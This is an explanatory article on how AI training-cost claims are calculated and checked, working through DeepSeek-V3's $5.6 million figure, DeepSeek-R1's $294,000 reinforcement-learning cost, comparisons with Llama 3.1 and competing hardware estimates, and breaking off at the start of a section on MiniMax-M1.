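# Low-cost training claims and permissively licensed AI weights: what is verified and what is not

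## What a training cost counts and what open weights are

A large language model is a program that computes which fragment of text is likely to come next in a passage. Developers train one by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training costs had been rising for years, and Cottier, Rahman and colleagues projected in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could pay. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which it described as comparable to the leading closed models, and let anyone download it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the training cost at $5.576 million.

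Other developers have since also claimed both that a model was cheap to train and that anyone may download it. Neither claim implies the other, since a company can keep a cheap model private or give away an expensive one. Anyone with an internet connection can check whether a model is available to download. The training cost is harder to check because it depends on which expenses the developer chose to count and on a few inputs that outsiders often cannot see.

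### Parameters, tokens and experts

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A token is the unit of text that the model processes, either a word or a piece of one. During pre-training, the model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens, and after each batch the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into a usable assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers and applying reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Pre-training took more than 95 percent of the chip time used to train DeepSeek-V3.

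Each layer of such a model contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which usually holds most of the parameters. In a dense model, every token uses all of those parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3 compares the numbers representing a token with a list of numbers for each expert and gives each expert a score between 0 and 1. It then sends the token through the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. The model also has shared experts, which process every token.

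Without correction, a few experts can receive most of the tokens while the rest go unused. DeepSeek therefore added an adjustable bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones. The bias affects which experts are chosen but not how their outputs are weighted.

A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Inkling, which the US company Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, sends each token to 6 of 256 experts and to 2 shared ones, according to its model card, *Inkling-NVFP4*. That makes 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters active, or about 4.2 percent by machine-learning author Raschka's calculation. This reduces the arithmetic, but anyone who runs the model must still store all 975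 billion parameters. That is one reason a mixture-of-experts model is less efficient to run than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, as noted by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development.

### From tokens to dollars

Two formulas connect these quantities to a price:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Cost = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

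Training compute is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. For each token, the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more operations, for a total of about six FLOPs per active parameter per token. This figure goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and was the common approximation by the time of *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024).

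The formula leaves out the arithmetic for attention, the step that compares tokens with one another. This arithmetic grows with the length of the passage. In a dense model of standard shape, its size relative to what the formula counts is roughly the passage length divided by twelve times the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. For a model 8,000 wide that trains on passages of 4,000 tokens, the omission is about 4 percent. At 100,000 tokens, it would slightly exceed everything the formula counts.

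The European Commission (2025) needs such estimates to decide which models fall under the stricter rules of the EU's AI Act. It gives the formula for dense models and multiplies by all the parameters. For a mixture of experts, Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the active experts, and the formula above does the same.

The second formula converts the number of operations into chip time, and chip time into money. Peak chip speed is the most operations per second the hardware can perform. Real runs fall well short of it because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, typically 30 to 50 percent in large runs, according to Epoch AI. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds into hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour.

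A hypothetical model has 240 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 12 billion × 20 trillion, or 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the run achieves 40 percent of that, one chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run takes one million GPU-hours. With 2,000 chips, that is 500 hours, or about three weeks. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs $2 million. Mistakenly using total parameters in the formula would give $40 million.

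The estimate is sensitive to the undisclosed inputs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this formula to estimate the cost of Chinese companies' runs. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour and 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pre-training. That utilisation is below the usual range because many of the chips were H800s, which match the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 but have slower memory and slower links to other chips. With those ranges, the invented run costs between $1.7 million and $8 million. The number format also matters, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. Denain and Wu raised the peak speed by about half for a model trained in an 8-bit format.

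Outsiders can also run the calculation backwards. If a developer publishes the active parameters, the tokens and the GPU-hours, they can work out the utilisation for a given chip. One million GPU-hours for the invented model gives 40 percent, which is plausible. A claim of 300,000 GPU-hours would be impossible, because the chips would have to run at 133 percent of their peak speed.

### The widening circles of cost

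A final training run is the computation that produced the released model, but what to include in that total is debatable. Under the European Commission's rules for counting compute, a developer that generates private training data must include the compute used to generate it, even for samples it discarded. A developer that starts from an existing model's weights must include the compute used to train them. But if it trains on another model's outputs, a technique called distillation, it may leave out the compute used to train that other model. It may also leave out evaluations and failed experiments. The total for the same final model can therefore be large or small, depending on how its developer obtained the training data and starting weights.

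Research compute is a wider measure that covers all the computing used to develop models, including experiments, failed runs and data generation. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to the final runs of released models. Cottier and colleagues had earlier assumed a much smaller gap, with a model's whole development taking 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. Their estimate covers a single model and draws on evidence from GPT-3 and its contemporaries, while the OpenAI figure includes basic research and models that the company never released. The 9.6 percent is also a share of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs probably made up a larger share of the calculations performed.

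Cottier and colleagues estimated that pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of four models from 2020 to 2023. They did not estimate the cost of the training data. Estimates for a whole company are rougher. Working from press reports, Epoch AI puts the 2025 expenses of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at $9.7 billion. Of that, $4.1 billion went to computing for research and training, $2.7 billion to running models for customers, and $2.9 billion to staff and everything else.

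The widest circle is the purchase of the chips. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, shows how far apart the circles lie, using the estimates of Cottier and colleagues:

| What the total covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Final training run: wear on the hardware, plus energy | $40 million |
| Wear on the hardware over the whole development | $90 million |
| Whole development, with research staff | more than $100 million |
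| Purchase of the hardware used for training | $800 million |

The $800 million bought machines that OpenAI or its suppliers could reuse, so it is not the price of GPT-4. It is the amount an organisation must raise, or persuade a cloud company to raise, before it can attempt such a run. A headline that compares one developer's final run with another's chip purchase is comparing different kinds of cost, which are the first and last rows of the table.

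### Renting and owning

A developer that rents chips pays the hourly price multiplied by the number of GPU-hours used. That price also covers the cloud company's profit and the hours when nobody rents the machines. A developer that owns its chips pays for them up front, and an accountant must then decide how much of their value each training run used up.

Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value each year, because newer chips offer more speed per dollar. They charged each run for the loss during the hours it used:

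Cost of owned chips ≈ value per chip × GPU-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly loss expressed as a continuous rate. When they applied both methods to models released up to the end of 2023, the rental method gave totals about twice as large on average. They consider it an overestimate for most frontier models, because the developers own their hardware or have private contracts. Epoch AI found, however, that OpenAI owned no significant amount of computing hardware in 2024.

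If the chips in the invented example cost $30,000 each, including their share of servers and network, one million GPU-hours use up about $1.1 million of their value. Electricity, which averaged 9 percent of the combined total in the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, brings this to about $1.2 million. Renting the same hours costs $2 million, and buying the 2,000 chips costs $60 million. A company could truthfully publish any of these three figures for the same three weeks of work. The $1.2 million figure also understates the owner's cost, because it leaves out the value the chips lose while idle between runs.

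### Open weights and fully open models

A model has open weights if others can download its trained parameters and run them, even if the developer keeps everything else private. Many such models are released under a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lets people use, modify and resell them with few conditions. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training).

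Thinking Machines Lab released the weights of its model Inkling under Apache 2.0 and says it trained the model on 45 trillion tokens. In *Inkling*, the software developer Willison (2026) found "almost nothing of interest" in the accompanying training data documentation. People can use the model, modify it and sell services based on it, but they cannot retrace how the company made it.

Open weights let outsiders check only part of a training-cost claim. Anyone who downloads a model can see its architecture, and therefore its number of active parameters, and can test how well it performs. The files do not record the number of training tokens, the GPU-hours, the utilisation, the price or any earlier experiments. For Inkling, 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens imply about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders can verify the parameter count from the files, but they have only the company's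 word for the token count. Releasing the training data and code would narrow that gap, and intermediate checkpoints would let outsiders test whether the model improved during training as the developer described.

### Four grades of evidence

Cost claims differ in how far an outsider can test them. Four grades capture the difference, here with the invented model as the example:

| Grade | When a claim earns it | Example |
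|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Someone outside the company has reproduced the result or audited the records | An auditor finds one million GPU-hours in the billing logs |
| Consistent | The figure fits the inputs that the developer disclosed | The published tokens, active parameters and GPU-hours imply 40 percent utilisation |
| Asserted | The developer disclosed too little for any check | The company announces "$2 million" and nothing else |
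| Contradicted | The disclosed inputs or outside evidence rule the figure out | The claimed GPU-hours imply 133 percent utilisation |

A grade of "consistent" does not rule out understatement, because the inputs come from the same company as the total. A developer that understated its tokens and its GPU-hours in the same proportion would pass the test. Every grade also applies only to the costs that the developer counted. An audit that confirmed $2 million for a final run would not verify the cost of the research compute behind it.

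A grade does not give a margin of error either. The European Commission asks developers, who can see their own records, for estimates of training compute accurate to within 30 percent. Epoch AI, without access to those records, allows its best estimates to be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and its most speculative ones, including the estimate for GPT-4, by a factor of 31.

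## DeepSeek-V3: rebuilding the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip made to comply with US export controls. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the company broke the cost down by stage:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
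| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Context extension is further training on longer passages, which raised the length of text the model can handle from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek counted the hours itself and assumed the $2 rental price, so $5.576 million is an estimate of what the hours were worth, not a record of what anyone paid. DeepSeek also says the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers train a model with and without a feature to see whether the feature helps.

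### From tokens to GPU-hours

The formula for training compute gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over 2.664 million GPU-hours, that would be about 343 trillion operations per second per chip.

The implied utilisation depends on the number format. According to Nvidia, an H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion operations per second in FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits, and at 989 trillion in the 16-bit format BF16. The H800 has the same peaks. DeepSeek ran most of the large matrix multiplications in FP8 and kept attention and a few other sensitive steps in higher precision, so neither peak is quite the right basis for calculating utilisation.

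The count of operations is also a little low, because the formula omits attention. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a hardware paper by DeepSeek's own staff, give 250 billion operations per token where the formula gives 222 billion. The two counts and the two peaks produce four answers:

| Operations counted | Utilisation against FP8 peak | Utilisation against BF16 peak |
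|---|---|---|
| Six per active parameter | 17% | 35% |
| DeepSeek's count, with attention | 19% | 39% |

Utilisation can also be calculated using both the FP8 and BF16 peaks. If the 222 billion operations ran at the FP8 peak and the other 28 billion at the BF16 peak, a chip would need 0.14 milliseconds per token. DeepSeek's chips took 0.65 milliseconds, so utilisation by this measure was about 22 percent.

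Epoch AI ran its own check in January 2025 and got 23 percent, assuming that DeepSeek had the slower plug-in-card version of the H800, with an FP8 peak of 1,500 trillion operations per second. Zhao and colleagues later described the chips as the faster SXM version, which lowers the figure to 17 percent. The correction does not change Epoch AI's conclusion that the reported hours fit the model and that there was no evidence of underreporting. Epoch AI thought the hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

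The reported training speed is also consistent with the GPU-hours. On 2,048 chips, the 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training take 54 days, and the full 2.788 million take 57. DeepSeek separately reported a pace of 3.7 days per trillion tokens, which comes to 55 days for pre-training.

Other training runs suggest that DeepSeek's chips ran at an ordinary speed. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that *Apertus-70B*, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, took about 6 million hours on H200 chips to train on about 15 trillion tokens. That is roughly 290 trillion operations per second per chip, somewhat below V3's 343 trillion. H100s ran faster in Nvidia's benchmark of the dense model Llama 3.1 405B, reaching about 43 percent of their FP8 peak. At that rate, V3's pre-training would have needed only 1.1 million GPU-hours.

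V3 fell so far short of that because DeepSeek spread the 256 experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight machines. Most tokens therefore had to travel to other chips and back, layer after layer. Each token is represented by 7,168 numbers, and Epoch AI estimated that sending these to eight experts in each of 58 layers, for 14.8 trillion tokens, moves about 10²⁰ bytes. At 50 gigabytes per second per chip, that would take 11 days, and training needs several such transfers, so communication alone could have taken longer than the whole run.

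DeepSeek got around much of this by sending each token to at most four machines, transmitting some data in 8-bit form, and scheduling transfers to run while the chips were calculating. It also assigned 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle traffic, and those units could not do arithmetic at the same time.

The context-extension hours can be rebuilt in the same way. DeepSeek trained for 1,000 steps on passages of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on passages of 128,000, about 126 billion tokens in total. That is less than 1 percent of the pre-training data, but it took 119,000 GPU-hours, about five times as much chip time per token as pre-training. Attention accounts for most of the difference. Given V3's published dimensions, the longer passages need roughly three times as many operations per token, and the extra operations are in attention, which DeepSeek did not run in FP8.

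### What the released files can prove

Outsiders can confirm the parameter counts. Epoch AI multiplied the dimensions in the published configuration file:

58 layers × 256 experts × 3 matrices × 2,048 × 7,168 ≈ 653 billion parameters

Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts, which accounts for about 20 billion of the 37 billion active parameters. The shared experts, attention blocks and remaining layers make up the rest.

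DeepSeek is the only source for the token count and the GPU-hours, and doubling both would leave the implied utilisation unchanged. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts both from general rules and comes close to DeepSeek's figures, with 13.4 trillion tokens and 2.5 million GPU-hours. Its token estimate uses a rule of 20 tokens per parameter that researchers derived from dense models, so the match with a mixture-of-experts model may be partly luck.

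Failed runs are just as hard to see from outside. DeepSeek says it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint and repeat part of the training. Even without such rollbacks, interruptions can add a good deal of training time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives utilisation as 21 percent in steady running but 18 percent once the warm-up after restarts is included, which makes a run about a sixth longer. Without DeepSeek's logs, outsiders cannot tell how many hours V3 lost this way or whether the total includes them.

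The GPU-hours therefore get the grade "consistent". The price per GPU-hour is an assumption, and others are equally defensible. Denain and Wu's range for Chinese developers, $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, puts the same run at $4.2 million to $8.4 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* used a price of about $1.16 and arrived at $2.9 million.

### Eleven times fewer hours than Llama 3.1

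Much of the surprise at V3 came from a comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024. Meta reports that training it took 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times V3's total. The table below uses the token count of 15.6 trillion from Lockwood's *Llama 3.1*, a set of technical notes on the model.

| | DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
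| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.66 million | 30.84 million | 11.6 |
| Operations per second per chip | 343 trillion | 341 trillion | 1.0 |

Almost the entire gap comes from active parameters, since Llama is a dense model. The speed per chip is practically identical, even though Meta trained in BF16 and DeepSeek mostly in FP8, which can in theory double the speed. FP8 and the rest of DeepSeek's engineering seem to have made up for the traffic between experts and the H800's slower links, without putting its chips ahead of Meta's. (With attention included, DeepSeek's chips come out about 12 percent faster.)

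Meta's GPU hours also cover more than uninterrupted pre-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's chips achieved 38 to 43 percent of their peak BF16 throughput while running, but the total hours imply about 35 percent.

At DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour, Llama's hours would cost about $62 million. The like-for-like saving is $56 million, far less than the billions that later comparisons suggested.

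Despite using fewer active parameters, the V3 base model beat Llama's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, including 61.6 against 49.0 on the MATH set of competition problems. Llama scored slightly higher on a few, including the question-answering test NaturalQuestions. V3's larger total of 671 billion parameters partly explains its lead. Epoch AI also compares V3 with the smaller Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute to train and scored well below V3. Epoch attributes the difference to better methods, and possibly better data.

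*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues from the same gap that better algorithms could keep improving models even if the supply of computing power stopped growing. The comparison with Llama favors that argument because Meta deliberately chose a standard design over a mixture of experts, so part of the elevenfold gap is due to Meta's caution. DeepSeek also needed a great many chips for the experiments that led to its improvements. The paper quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on shipments of advanced chips.

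### A collapsed barrier or an existing trend

When the technical report came out, Willison concluded in a post, *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, that a frontier-class model, by 2024 standards, could now be trained for less than $6 million. Many people drew the same conclusion a month later, when DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 brought V3 to wide attention and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent.

The conclusion holds for a team that already has the recipe, the training code, the data and a cluster of 2,048 chips, so $5.6 million is roughly what it would cost to train V3 a second time. DeepSeek published the weights and a detailed description, but not the training data. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that the cost would be true at face value if DeepSeek had released all its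 data and code. But he thought only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of optimisation well.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepted DeepSeek's number and disputed its significance. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), argued that V3 lay on a curve the industry had been following for years. His argument runs as follows:

1. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 4 each year.
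2. Anthropic trained its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay, so by January 2025 a model of equal quality should have cost 3 to 4 times less.
3. V3 was weaker than Sonnet, by an amount worth about another factor of 2 in training cost.
4. A model like V3 should therefore cost up to 8 times less than Sonnet.

Amodei said only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If it cost $30 million, that was 5.4 times the cost of V3, and if it cost $45 million, 8 times. Either ratio would put V3 on the trend or slightly short of it, as he claims.

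The argument rests mainly on the annual factor of 4, which Amodei offers as a guess. A 2020 paper from his team estimated the gain from algorithms alone at a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, the expected eightfold saving shrinks to about 3.4-fold, and V3 looks well ahead of the trend. He has good reasons for a higher figure, since the older estimate leaves out hardware and progress has probably sped up, but the result depends on how much higher. The factor of 2 for quality is similarly uncertain. It relies partly on Anthropic's internal tests, while V3 and Sonnet scored roughly the same on the public benchmarks that Willison cited. Without that factor, V3 would be expected to cost a third or a quarter as much as Sonnet, and its actual cost was lower still if Sonnet cost $30 million.

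The choice of baseline also matters. Llama 3.1 came out five months before V3, and a fourfold annual decline implies a 1.8-fold reduction over that time. But Llama 3.1 used more than 11 times as much compute as V3. Amodei would presumably reply that Llama was less efficient than the trend at the time, which is plausible given its conservative design.

Amodei had a stake in the answer, because he headed a competitor and was arguing in the same essay for stricter controls on chip exports to China. Epoch AI, which had no such stake, reached a compatible view. Its best guess was that DeepSeek trailed the leading US laboratories in software efficiency by about six months. On balance, the evidence favours Amodei's claim that V3 did not fundamentally change the economics of training. It supports his stronger claim, that V3 was "on-trend at best", only if one accepts his figures for Sonnet.

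### The experiments behind the run

The technical report gives enough detail to calculate a minimum for the research compute that the $5.6 million figure excludes. DeepSeek tested two of V3's features, its method for balancing the experts and its training on predicting two tokens ahead, by training pairs of models, one with the feature and one without. The four larger models had about 229 billion parameters each and were each trained on 540 to 578 billion tokens. The four smaller ones had about 16 billion parameters each and were each trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. Based on active parameters, the eight runs used about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in total, or 11 percent of the compute used for V3's pre-training.

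DeepSeek also compared FP8 with BF16 on two models of similar sizes, for about a trillion tokens. If each comparison took two new runs, the total rises to about 19 percent, or roughly $1 million at V3's rate. This total covers only the experiments reported in the paper.

Lambert estimated the total for pre-training experiments at 2 to 4 times the compute that DeepSeek reported, or $11 million to $22 million at the same price. He based this on the common practice of testing ideas in thousands of small runs before committing to a large one. His own team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the post-training of a single release, Tülu 3. He had no access to DeepSeek's records, so the estimate is an informed guess, but a multiple of this size is easier to believe than the 19 percent that is visible.

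The post-training figure of 5,000 GPU-hours, or two and a half hours on the full cluster, needs the same caution. DeepSeek used outputs from an R1-series model to help teach V3 to reason, but the cost table has no line for developing that model or generating those outputs.

Lambert suggested that the whole company costs about $500 million a year to run, with most of that going to chips. He noted that the technical report lists 139 technical authors, whose pay could easily exceed $10 million a year, and that electricity for a cluster of more than 10,000 chips would cost over $10 million. He did not know whether DeepSeek owned or rented the chips, and he gave his estimate wide error bars. He later added a note to the post acknowledging that DeepSeek had openly stated what its figure excluded, and that his criticism applied mainly to the public reaction.

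### The $1.6 billion in servers

The highest competing figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, and another $944 million to operate. They called the $6 million headline wrong and compared it to quoting one part of a bill of materials as the cost of the whole product.

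They started from the number of chips they believed DeepSeek had access to, around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They also believed it had ordered many more H20s, a weaker model that Nvidia could still sell in China. At $1.6 billion for 50,000 chips, each chip and its share of the server would cost $32,000, which is a reasonable price.

The chip count is much harder to assess. Patel and colleagues do not name their sources for it, and the detailed model behind the estimate is a paid product. They express confidence only in a lower figure of more than $500 million in hardware spending over the company's history. DeepSeek also shares the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it, and the two use them for trading and serving customers as well as research. Amodei's figure of about $1 billion for the same fleet does not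 independently confirm the count, because he relied on reports of the 50,000 chips and cited SemiAnalysis for the mix. The estimate's grade is "asserted".

Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek built V3's network to connect up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". This supports the reported size of the training cluster but doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek had elsewhere.

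Even if the $1.6 billion is accurate, it does not contradict the $5.6 million. A rental price already includes a share of the hardware's cost, and V3 used a small part of the fleet for two months. Under the method that Cottier and colleagues use for owned chips, V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours used up about $3.3 million of hardware value, assuming $32,000 per chip and excluding electricity.

| Question | Estimate | Where the estimate comes from |
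|---|---|---|
| How much hardware value did the official run use up? | $3.3 million | SemiAnalysis's implied price per chip, losing 28 percent of its value a year |
| What would it cost to rent the chips for that run? | $5.6 million | DeepSeek's hours at an assumed $2 |
| What would it cost to buy the 2,048 chips, with servers? | $66 million | SemiAnalysis's implied price per chip |
| What does a year of running DeepSeek cost? | about $500 million | Lambert's rough estimate |
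| What did all the servers cost that DeepSeek shares with High-Flyer? | $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis's chip count |

A competitor can use the second or third row of the table to judge whether it could afford to repeat the run. The last two rows are more useful to a government that wants to know what it takes to build a company capable of designing V3, but their numbers are the least certain in the table. Running all year, 50,000 chips would supply 438 million GPU-hours, and V3's official training took 0.6 percent of that. Nobody outside the two companies knows how they divided the rest between trading, customers and research, so the fleet's price cannot be used to calculate what the research for V3 cost.

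## DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M1 and s1: the cost of training on top of an existing model

The $5.6 million figure for V3 covered a whole training run. Three lower figures from 2025 cover much less: $294,000 for DeepSeek's R1, $534,700 for MiniMax-M1, and 26 minutes on 16 chips for s1, which a group of mostly university researchers built. R1, M1 and s1 are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Each team took an existing model, called the base model, trained it further, and published a figure for that last stage alone, excluding the cost of the base model.

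The low figure is right for someone who can download the base model for free, but it is misleading when readers compare it with the cost of building a model from scratch.

### What reinforcement learning needs from a base model

DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes 16 answers to the same question. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it is wrong, leaving aside a separate reward for following the required format. The software then calculates how far each answer beat the rest of its group:

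Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

If all 16 answers are wrong, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Before this training, V3's base model solved 15.6 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition. At that success rate, 93 percent of groups of 16 answers contain at least one correct answer. At 1 percent, only 15 percent of groups would, and most of the chip time would be wasted. Epoch AI concluded that most of the difficulty in making R1 was getting a strong, cheap and fast base model.

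### DeepSeek-R1: $294,000 on top of V3

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence and did not say what it had cost. The figure appeared that September, in the supplement to the company's paper in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The updated preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks it down by stage:

| Stage | Chips and duration | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
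|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek's first attempt, R1-Zero, used reinforcement learning alone. It reached 77.9 percent on AIME 2024, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. So DeepSeek went back to V3's base model, fine-tuned it on thousands of cleaned-up R1-Zero answers and applied reinforcement learning again. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added some 200,000 examples of other kinds, including part of V3's fine-tuning data, and trained the base model on the whole set. A last round of reinforcement learning produced R1, which scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, against 79.2 for OpenAI's o1 and 39.2 for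 V3.

The paper discloses enough to test the largest item in the table. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers. Epoch AI had read an average length of about 4,000 tokens off DeepSeek's charts, and it reckoned on 8 operations per active parameter for each token written and learned from. That comes to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Spread over 101,000 GPU-hours, each chip managed about 17 trillion operations per second, a twentieth of its speed during V3's pre-training. (Answers grew longer late in the run, so the true figure is somewhat higher.)

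The way the run worked could explain this low speed. In each round, DeepSeek's chips generated 8,192 answers and then used them for 16 training steps. The run completed 650 rounds in 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per round. A model generates tokens one after another, and a round cannot finish before its longest answer does. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, answers of those lengths take 11 and 22 minutes. If every round included an answer of the maximum length, generating those answers would take 143 hours in total and leave 55 for everything else. The reported duration is therefore plausible, and the $294,000 figure is graded "consistent".

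DeepSeek describes the 10,400 steps, with 32 questions each, as 1.6 passes through its data, which implies a pool of 208,000 questions. However, the paper lists at most 88,000 reasoning questions. The mismatch remained after peer review, but it does not affect the cost, which depends on the number of steps.

Before DeepSeek published any figures for this part of the training, Epoch AI estimated that it cost about $1 million. Epoch AI assumed 65,536 answers per step, as in DeepSeek's earlier work, and named that assumption as its largest uncertainty. The actual number of answers was 128 times smaller, but the estimate was only 3.4 times too high because the chips ran far more slowly than Epoch AI had assumed.

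Adding V3's training brings the total to 2.935 million GPU-hours and $5.87 million, of which R1's own stages make up 5 percent. This total still omits the research behind both models. For R1, the omissions include trials on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips and did not price, and the work of people who rewrote reasoning examples in a more natural style and checked the results. This cost table also has no line for the earlier R1-series model that helped to train V3.

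Many headlines, such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, left out the base model, which accounts for 95 percent of the cost. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech's massive AI spending* compared the $294,000 with Amodei's forecast that building a new model could one day cost $100 billion. ITPro did mention the $6 million base model, but even with that included, it was comparing the rental value of a past run with a prediction about future models.

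### What the referees could check

ITPro also wrote that peer review appeared to have vindicated DeepSeek. R1 was probably the first major language model to be peer reviewed, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of *Nature*'s own news report. In response to the referees, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and added details about the training data and safety. The referees also pressed for more detail on how DeepSeek kept test questions out of the training data, according to a post on the research community site cdmHUB.

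The paper now explains that DeepSeek deleted any training text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution. This removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek acknowledges that the filter misses paraphrases. A test that did not exist when DeepSeek collected the data is a better safeguard. On one such test, AIME 2025, R1 solved 75 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for o1.

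The most contentious question was whether R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers thought it had. Such distillation would have made R1 cheaper by shifting part of its cost to a competitor. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. It acknowledged that V3's base model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", but said it had not added such material on purpose.

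Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be 100 percent sure. Other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method reassured him, because they suggested that it worked well enough without OpenAI's outputs. These attempts are good evidence that DeepSeek did not need to use OpenAI's outputs, but only the unpublished training data could establish whether it did.

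Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* reported that outside scientists could also query the model. Querying it doesn't show how much chip time training took, so after peer review the $294,000 figure still depends on DeepSeek's own account.

### MiniMax-M1: $534,700 for three weeks

The Chinese company MiniMax published a similar figure three months before DeepSeek gave its own. It released M1 in June 2025 under Apache 2.0. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) puts the cost of renting 512 H800s for the model's three weeks of reinforcement learning at $534,700.

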